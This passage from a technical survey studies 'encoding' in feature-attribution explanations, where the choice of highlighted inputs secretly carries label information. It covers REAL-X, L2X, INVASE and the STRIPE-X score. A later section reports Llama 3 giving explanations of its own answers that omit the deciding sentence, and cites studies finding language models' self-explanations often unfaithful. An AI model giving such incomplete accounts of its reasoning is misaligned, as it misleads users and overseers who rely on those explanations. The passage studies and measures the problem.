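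ENCODE-METER, however, falls from 0.102 to 0.006 nats. It is based on whether the method selected one exact set, such as x1 and the fourth noise input. Given the values in that set, the chance of this is now 5 percent instead of 50, and learning whether such a rare event happened gives little information on average. With a weight of 20, the explanation scores −0.56, above the −0.61 for always showing x1. It would take a weight of 28 to put the explanation below always showing x1, and 42 to put it below always showing x3. The necessary weight grows without limit as the number of noise inputs increases.

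This dilution could also matter outside artificial examples. A method that highlights 50 pixels in a photograph will seldom produce the same selection twice, so each indicator E_v is almost always 0. ENCODE-METER could then be very small even if the selections strongly predict the label, and there would be few examples from which to estimate it. The difference between the best log-likelihood with and without the selection is a more direct measure and avoids the dilution. In the three-input example it is 0.116 nats, however many noise inputs one adds. Estimating it still requires a model that can learn from rarely repeated selections.

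Strong detection may also be the wrong aim. Suppose a method shows x3 and the copied input, but leaves out x3 in a random 1 percent of cases. This method technically encodes, so a strong detector must rank it below one that always highlights hair colour. Most users would prefer the first method, and STRIPE-X with a weight of 20 also ranks it higher, with a score of about −0.33.

### Testing without a score

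Oosterhuis and colleagues provide a check that needs neither a weight nor an estimate of probabilities. Under their stricter definition, a method leaks if it can treat two cases differently even though the values it shows for one are the same in the other, so a single such pair proves that it leaks. In the example with the ten noise inputs, changing only x3 in any case produces such a pair, because the method then selects a different set although the values it showed before have not changed.

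The check doesn't measure how much a method leaks, and it also flags methods whose selections depend on irrelevant noise. Failing to find a pair is inconclusive unless one can try every possible input.

Ellinson and colleagues instead use artificial data in which they know the important inputs, and count how often a method leaves one out. For jointly trained selectors and predictors, the omission rates were often close to the minimum from their proof about inputs that matter only through their range, so training does find such solutions. Their own method showed no sign of the problem, even with highly correlated inputs. But counting omissions requires knowing the correct explanation in advance, which is rarely possible with real data.

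## Explanations that hide the input deciding what matters

Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged, so hospitals measure it in patients with chest pain. In 2021, Jethani and colleagues used it as a medical example of a control-flow input, which controls which other inputs determine the label, in this case whether the patient dies. Abnormal troponin suggests a heart problem, so a heart scan helps to predict death. If troponin is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may predict death better.

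An explanation method could use the troponin level to choose between the two images and then highlight only the chosen image. This is marginal encoding, and it is harder to notice than a code built from height and hair colour because the highlighted image is relevant to that patient.

### What a user misses without the blood test

Suppose that half of the patients have abnormal troponin, that each image looks bad in half of the patients, and that the three results are independent. Suppose also that the risk of death is 30 percent if the image that matters for a patient looks bad and 2 percent if it looks good.

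| Highlighted image | Risk given the image alone | Risk given the image and its selection |
|---|---|---|
| Bad heart scan | 23% | 30% |
| Good heart scan | 9% | 2% |

The figures for the chest X-ray are the same. The middle column includes patients with normal troponin, whose risk averages 16 percent whatever their heart scan looks like. The last column leaves them out, because the method highlights the scan only when troponin is abnormal.

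A doctor who sees a good heart scan next to a predicted risk of 2 percent might conclude that a good scan is reassuring for anyone with chest pain. For a patient with normal troponin, that conclusion would be wrong by 14 percentage points on average.

Puli and colleagues also warn that such explanations can be confusing. Two patients may have identical heart scans and chest X-rays and differ only in their troponin levels. Yet the explanation shows the scan for one patient and the X-ray for the other, and leaves out troponin for both.

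In real patients, the three results would not be independent, since a damaged heart often looks abnormal on a scan. If the scan always showed whether troponin was abnormal, the highlighted values would determine which inputs were highlighted, and the explanation would not encode. Puli and colleagues' general proof therefore assumes that the images do not determine the control-flow input. It also assumes that the same image implies a different risk depending on that input, as in the table.

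### Why joint training drops the deciding input

Jethani and colleagues prove that training a selector and predictor together favours explanations of this kind. They treat the label as the outcome of a decision tree. The value of an input, such as troponin, determines which branch to follow at each split. Each path ends in a leaf with its own set of inputs and its own rule for computing the label's probabilities from them. A path's control-flow inputs are those used at its splits but not in its leaf.

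The proof compares two selectors.

1. The first highlights every input on the path, including those at the branches. Its predictor has all the relevant values and predicts as well as possible.
2. The second highlights only the inputs in the leaf. Since no two leaves use the same set, its predictor can work out from the mask which leaf applies, and it predicts equally well.
3. The second selector highlights fewer inputs and so incurs a smaller penalty. Its total score is therefore better.

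In the hospital example, the predictor would learn to apply the rule for abnormal troponin whenever it receives a heart scan, without needing the blood test.

The proof requires each leaf to use a different set of inputs, though the sets may overlap. Suppose a large heart on the scan meant a higher risk with abnormal troponin and a lower risk with normal troponin. Both leaves would then use only the scan, so highlighting it would not reveal which rule applies, and the proof would not cover this case.

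INVASE penalizes each input it selects, as the proof requires. L2X instead selects a fixed number of inputs, but Jethani and colleagues say that it also omits control-flow inputs if that number is no larger than necessary.

The proof shows only that the second selector beats the first, not that it is the best. When the full input determines the label, a selector can do better than either by highlighting a single input that stands for the class, as in the earlier proof about joint training.

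### Tests with a known switch

Jethani and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data of a type that the papers on L2X and INVASE had also used. Each example has eleven independent, normally distributed inputs. The label is 1 with probability 1 / (1 + f(x)), and there are three versions of f:

- f_A uses x1 and x2, and equals exp(x1x2);
- f_B uses x3 to x6, and equals exp(x3² + x4² + x5² + x6² − 4);
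- f_C uses x7 to x10 in a more complicated formula.

Each dataset combines two functions, and x11 determines which one applies. In the first dataset, for example, f_A applies when x11 is negative and f_B applies otherwise. A complete explanation should therefore always highlight x11. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method highlighted it. The methods include BASE-X, the jointly trained control for REAL-X.

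| Formulas in the dataset | REAL-X | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_A and f_B | 100.0% | 24.3% | 41.1% | 35.0% |
| f_A and f_C | 100.0% | 31.2% | 47.2% | 24.5% |
| f_B and f_C | 100.0% | 61.5% | 37.6% | 27.2% |

REAL-X always highlighted x11 because it trains its predictor on random masks. That predictor cannot learn to infer that x11 is negative from the fact that x1 and x2 are visible, so the selector has to show x11 for the predictor to apply the right formula with confidence.

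The proof suggests that the rates for the other methods should be zero. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's rates to incomplete optimisation. L2X could sometimes highlight more inputs than it needed, so it could include x11 without leaving out a needed one. It highlighted x11 most often on the third dataset, where both formulas use four inputs and the limit was five.

The comparison is not perfectly even, because the methods used different penalties. Jethani and colleagues tried the same penalties for REAL-X, INVASE and BASE-X and kept the one that gave each method the best accuracy. This was 0.05 or 0.1 for REAL-X and 0.125 to 0.2 for the other two. A smaller penalty makes any method more likely to include another input, so it may have contributed to the difference. But a perfectly trained joint method would leave out x11 at any penalty above zero.

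REAL-X also highlighted more irrelevant inputs. On the first dataset, 10.7 percent of the inputs it highlighted were irrelevant, compared with 1.3 percent for INVASE and BASE-X. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that REAL-X's predictor work with random selections of inputs.

The missing input barely affected accuracy when Jethani and colleagues measured it with EVAL-X. On the first dataset, accuracy was 68.6 percent for REAL-X, 68.5 percent for BASE-X and 68.4 percent for L2X. AUROC separated the methods somewhat better, with 0.774 for REAL-X and 0.740 to 0.762 for the others. They also trained 2,048 models, one for every subset of the eleven inputs. With these models, AUROC was 0.798 for REAL-X and 0.773 for BASE-X, the next-best method.

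These gaps are much smaller than those on handwritten digits because the inputs in a leaf are still good evidence without x11, while a single pixel is almost useless without the code. An explanation that leaves out the deciding input can therefore look nearly as good as a complete one.

### REAL-X with room for one input

In these experiments, REAL-X could always add x11, though doing so incurred a penalty. When Puli and colleagues later ran it with a limit of one input, it produced encoding explanations.

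In the three-input example, x3 determines whether the label copies x1 or x2, so the complete explanation needs both x3 and the copied input. The best explanation with only one input encodes. Training the predictor on random masks does not prevent this, because the selector can still use x3 to choose the input that the label copies.

A penalty can have the same effect as a limit. Suppose the penalty is λ nats for each input shown. In this example, REAL-X's best selection depends on λ as follows.

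| Penalty per input | Best selection | Encodes? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.116 | Two inputs that predict as well as all three | No |
| Between 0.116 and 0.252 | One input that agrees with the likely label | Yes |
| Above 0.252 | Nothing | No |

The first boundary is the gain from adding x3 to the copied input, which raises the score from −0.441 to −0.325. The second is the gain from showing the copied input instead of nothing, which raises the score from −0.693 to −0.441. Raising the penalty to get shorter explanations may therefore push REAL-X from a complete explanation to an encoding one.

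In Puli and colleagues' simulations, REAL-X agreed with the marginal explanation on at least 80 percent of inputs. On the coin-flip data, breaking ties between x1 and x2 at random would give only 75 percent agreement on average, so the disagreements don't suggest that REAL-X found a better kind of explanation.

### Dogs, cats and a coloured patch

Puli and colleagues repeated the test on images assembled from photographs of dogs and cats. Each image measures 64 × 64 pixels and has four square patches. The two left patches are both blue or both red, and the two right patches show one animal above another. The label is the species of the upper animal if the colour is blue and of the lower animal if it is red. The colour and the two photographs are independent of one another. The researchers used 8,000 images for training, 2,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

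They built three encoding explanations and two non-encoding ones. The next table gives their scores, and higher is better in every column. The ROAR scores have the opposite sign from those given earlier, so the best possible score is 0.69, which occurs when the remaining patches don't help predict the label. STRIPE-X is the EVAL-X score minus 20 times the estimated encoding, and a score below −0.69 indicates encoding.

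| Patches that the method highlights | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colour patch and the animal that sets the label | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The upper or lower colour patch, depending on the predicted label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best matches the prediction | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
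| The animal that sets the label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

The last row shows marginal encoding. ROAR gives it the same score as the complete explanation in the first row. EVAL-X ranks it below the complete explanation but above the explanation that always shows the lower animal, which is not encoding. Only STRIPE-X ranks all three encoding explanations below the two non-encoding ones.

The ROAR figures also show how far a trained network can be from an ideal one. In the third row, the position of the missing colour patch reveals the label, so an ideal retrained network would lower the score to nearly zero. The reported score is 0.51, so the network evidently learned only part of this simple code.

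When Puli and colleagues trained REAL-X to highlight one of the four patches, it chose the same patch as the marginal explanation on every image. They computed the exact average over the four possible selections during training, so noise from random draws cannot explain the result.

We can see what the selector gained by calculating the scores for perfectly recognisable animals. A colour patch alone scores −0.693. Always showing the lower animal scores −0.562, because that animal matches the label 75 percent of the time (whenever the colour is red, and by chance in half of the other cases). Showing the animal that sets the label scores −0.288, because the predictor still gives the species shown a probability of 0.75, but that species is now always correct. Adding the colour would raise the score to 0, but the limit rules that out.

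The perfect agreement is more than the score requires. If both animals are dogs, the clearer photograph would serve at least as well, whichever one sets the label. REAL-X still followed the colour every time, perhaps because that rule is simple for a network to learn.

### How much encoding the scores imply

Subtracting the two scores and dividing by the weight of 20 recovers Puli and colleagues' estimates of ENCODE-METER. For marginal encoding, this gives (0.87 − 0.41) / 20 = 0.023 nats.

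With perfectly recognisable animals, the value can be calculated directly. Suppose the explanation shows a dog in the upper patch.

1. Given the dog alone, the label is "dog" with probability 0.75, so its entropy is H(0.75) = 0.562 nats.
2. Half the time, the method selected this patch. The label is then certainly "dog", and the entropy is zero.
3. The other half of the time, the method did not select it. The lower animal then sets the label, so the entropy is log 2 = 0.693.
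4. ENCODE-METER is therefore 0.562 − ½ × 0.693 = 0.216 nats.

The experiment's estimate is only about a tenth of this. The next table makes the same comparison for the other explanations whose ideal value does not depend on how the method breaks ties.

| Patches that the method highlights | Estimate implied by the scores | Value with perfect recognition |
|---|---|---|
| A colour patch and the animal that sets the label | 0.002 | 0 |
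| Always the lower animal | 0 | 0 |
| The upper or lower colour patch, depending on the predicted label | 0.263 | 0.693 |
| The animal that sets the label | 0.023 | 0.216 |

Imperfect recognition accounts for part of the gap. With the colour and the right animal, the predictor scored −0.34 instead of 0, about what it would score if it identified the species with 90 percent confidence. The images then closely resemble the three-input example, whose EVAL-X scores of −0.325, −0.441 and −0.611 are near the reported −0.34, −0.41 and −0.61. In that example, ENCODE-METER is 0.102 nats, still more than four times the estimate.

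The rest of the shortfall probably comes from the second model, which predicts the selection with and without the label. For position-based encoding, it only needs to learn that one label goes with the upper patch and the other with the lower. For marginal encoding, it needs to recognise the animal and compare it with the label. This is harder, and the model's estimate is further from the ideal value.

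The underestimate makes the result depend heavily on the weight. With the reported estimate, the marginal explanation scores below −0.69 only if the weight is above about 12. At a weight of 10, it would score −0.64 and appear not to encode. With the ideal value of 0.216, a weight of 1.4 would have been enough. The explanation still encodes because of how the researchers built it, and the underestimate doesn't contradict the theorem about STRIPE-X, which assumes exact probabilities.

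A STRIPE-X score above the threshold is weak evidence that an unfamiliar explanation is sound, because the second model may have failed to detect the encoding.

### When the highest attention weight encodes

Many neural networks use attention, which gives each input a weight and adds up the weighted inputs. Puli and colleagues show with a constructed example that using the input with the highest weight as the explanation can encode, even if the model's predictions are as good as possible.

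The construction does not work as printed. It sets x1 to zero whenever x1 has no effect on the label, so a nonzero x1 already reveals the control-flow input. The printed weights also favour the control-flow input, which would then appear in the explanation. A few changes produce a working example.

Let x1 and x2 each be 1 or 2, and let x3 be 1 or −1. The three inputs are independent, and each input's two values are equally likely. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. The label is 1 with probability σ(x1) if x3 = 1, and with probability σ(−x2) if x3 = −1. The model works as follows, where κ is a large positive number.

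1. Give x1 the score κ × x3 × x1, give x2 the score −κ × x3 × x2, and give x3 a score of 0.
2. Take the exponential of each score and divide by their sum. This yields three attention weights that add up to 1.
3. Multiply x1 by its weight and −x2 by its weight, add the two results, and apply σ.

If x3 = 1, the score for x1 is positive and the score for x2 is negative, so nearly all the weight goes to x1 and the output is close to σ(x1). If x3 = −1, nearly all the weight goes to x2, and the output is close to σ(−x2). With κ = 10, the top input always gets more than 99.99 percent of the weight. The predictions approach the true probabilities as κ grows.

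The explanation is always x1 or x2, never x3. The table compares the probability that the label is 1 with and without knowledge of the selection.

| Highlighted value | Given the value alone | Given the value and its selection |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 46% | 73% |
| x1 = 2 | 54% | 88% |
| x2 = 1 | 54% | 27% |
| x2 = 2 | 46% | 12% |

In the first row, the value alone makes label 0 slightly more likely, but the value and the fact that it was selected together make label 1 much more likely. The top attention weight is on the number the model uses for its output. But x3 sets the weights and gets almost no weight itself, so a user who looks only at the top weight will miss x3.

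This example proves that attention can encode, but it doesn't show that attention usually does. Trained language models also have many layers of attention, and the highest weight in one layer doesn't necessarily correspond to a single word of the text.

### Reviews that reverse themselves

Puli and colleagues also tested explanations that a language model writes about its own answers. They generated 10,000 short reviews, each with one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film. Each review ends with either "that is it", which leaves the adjectives as they are, or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", which swaps them. The ending is a control-flow input because it determines which adjective describes the film.

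They asked Llama 3, Meta's language model, whether each film review was positive or negative and which words it had based its answer on. The prompt explained the task with two worked examples and told the model to think step by step and to list every word it had looked at. An explanation that followed this last instruction would not encode, because the words shown would determine the selection.

In more than 70 percent of the data, the model highlighted the adjective that described the film but left out the final sentence, which determined which adjective that was. In one review, "resplendent" described the day and "hollow" described the film, and the model highlighted only "hollow". When the researchers changed the ending so that the adjectives switched roles, it highlighted only "resplendent".

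To calculate STRIPE-X, Puli and colleagues kept the reviews with the five most common selections, 8,136 in all. They used 6,102 for training, 1,017 for validation and 1,017 for testing. Two fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, served as the EVAL-X predictor and as the model that guesses the selection. The EVAL-X score was −0.497 and ENCODE-METER was 0.114 nats, so

STRIPE-X = −0.497 − 20 × 0.114 = −2.78,

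far below the threshold of −0.69. Unlike the result for the images, this one hardly depends on the weight, since any weight above about 1.7 would put the score below the threshold.

The explanation is misleading even though the highlighted word describes the film. A reader would infer that "hollow" made the review negative and expect another review with "hollow" in the same place to be negative, but with the other ending it could be positive. Puli and colleagues point out that researchers use explanations from large language models to train smaller models. A small model trained on explanations like this one might learn to ignore the ending.

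The prompt may have encouraged the omission, because it contained conflicting instructions to list every word the model had looked at and to give "as few words as possible". A person given the same prompt might also answer "hollow", treating the ending as part of the instructions rather than a reason for the sentiment. The result applies only to the final list of words, and the ending could still appear in the model's step-by-step reasoning, which a user might see.

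The experiment was also limited to a single model, from 2024, and to reviews from one template with a very unusual ending. Leaving out the rarer selections removed 19 percent of the reviews, which may have included some of the more complete explanations. If the 70 percent figure covers only the remaining reviews, it corresponds to at least 57 percent of all 10,000.

### Later tests of language models' explanations

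Several papers from 2025 and 2026 test what language models mention when they explain an answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) identifies the concepts in a question that most affect a model's answer, then checks whether the explanation mentions them. It tests three language models on two sets of questions and finds that plausible explanations can leave out what influenced the answer.

This approach would also expose the problem in the film reviews. Changing the ending can reverse the answer, so an explanation that omits the ending would count against the model. The test does not need a second model to guess selections, but someone has to think of changing the ending.

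A model could avoid omissions by mentioning everything, so *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* favours a correlation between the effect of an inserted word and whether the explanation mentions it. Repeating the whole input does not raise this correlation, because the explanation then mentions words with little effect as often as words with a large effect. ENCODE-METER lacks this safeguard, since highlighting the whole input brings it to zero.

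*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. It tests whether a second model predicts a language model's behaviour more accurately after reading that language model's explanations. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model that wrote the explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong.

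The gain grew steadily with size across six Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among proprietary models, and stronger reasoning brought limited improvement. The paper also classes 5 to 15 percent of explanations as highly misleading.

Whether such a test penalises encoding depends on what the second model has to predict. "Hollow" would be an excellent clue to the answer for the same review, even without the ending, but it would lead the model to the wrong answer if the ending had changed. The average result can still be good despite such omissions if few test questions have an input that works like the ending.

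A language model can give different answers and explanations for the same prompt, which complicates all of these tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for language models' explanations of themselves, partly for this reason. If the highlighted word changes between a pair of reviews, the change could be due to chance. An average over thousands of reviews, such as ENCODE-METER, is less vulnerable because random variation unrelated to the label does not count as encoding.

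Puli and colleagues suggest that language models may need an extensive search over prompts, or fine-tuning guided by STRIPE-X, to produce explanations that do not encode. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) takes a related approach, training models to mention what changed their decisions.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses a feature-attribution method to find the most influential word in each text, and trains models on explanations that name it. The researchers acknowledge that fully faithful explanations are not available as training data, and aim only for explanations more faithful than the models' original ones. They compared the two kinds of explanation on 1,000 examples from the sentiment dataset Sentiment140.

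These training explanations each name exactly one word, the same limit that made REAL-X encode. When a review reverses its adjectives, an explanation needs both "hollow" to show the sentiment and "reverse" to show that it is reversed. A model that learned to name only the adjective describing the film would produce marginal encoding, however influential that adjective was.
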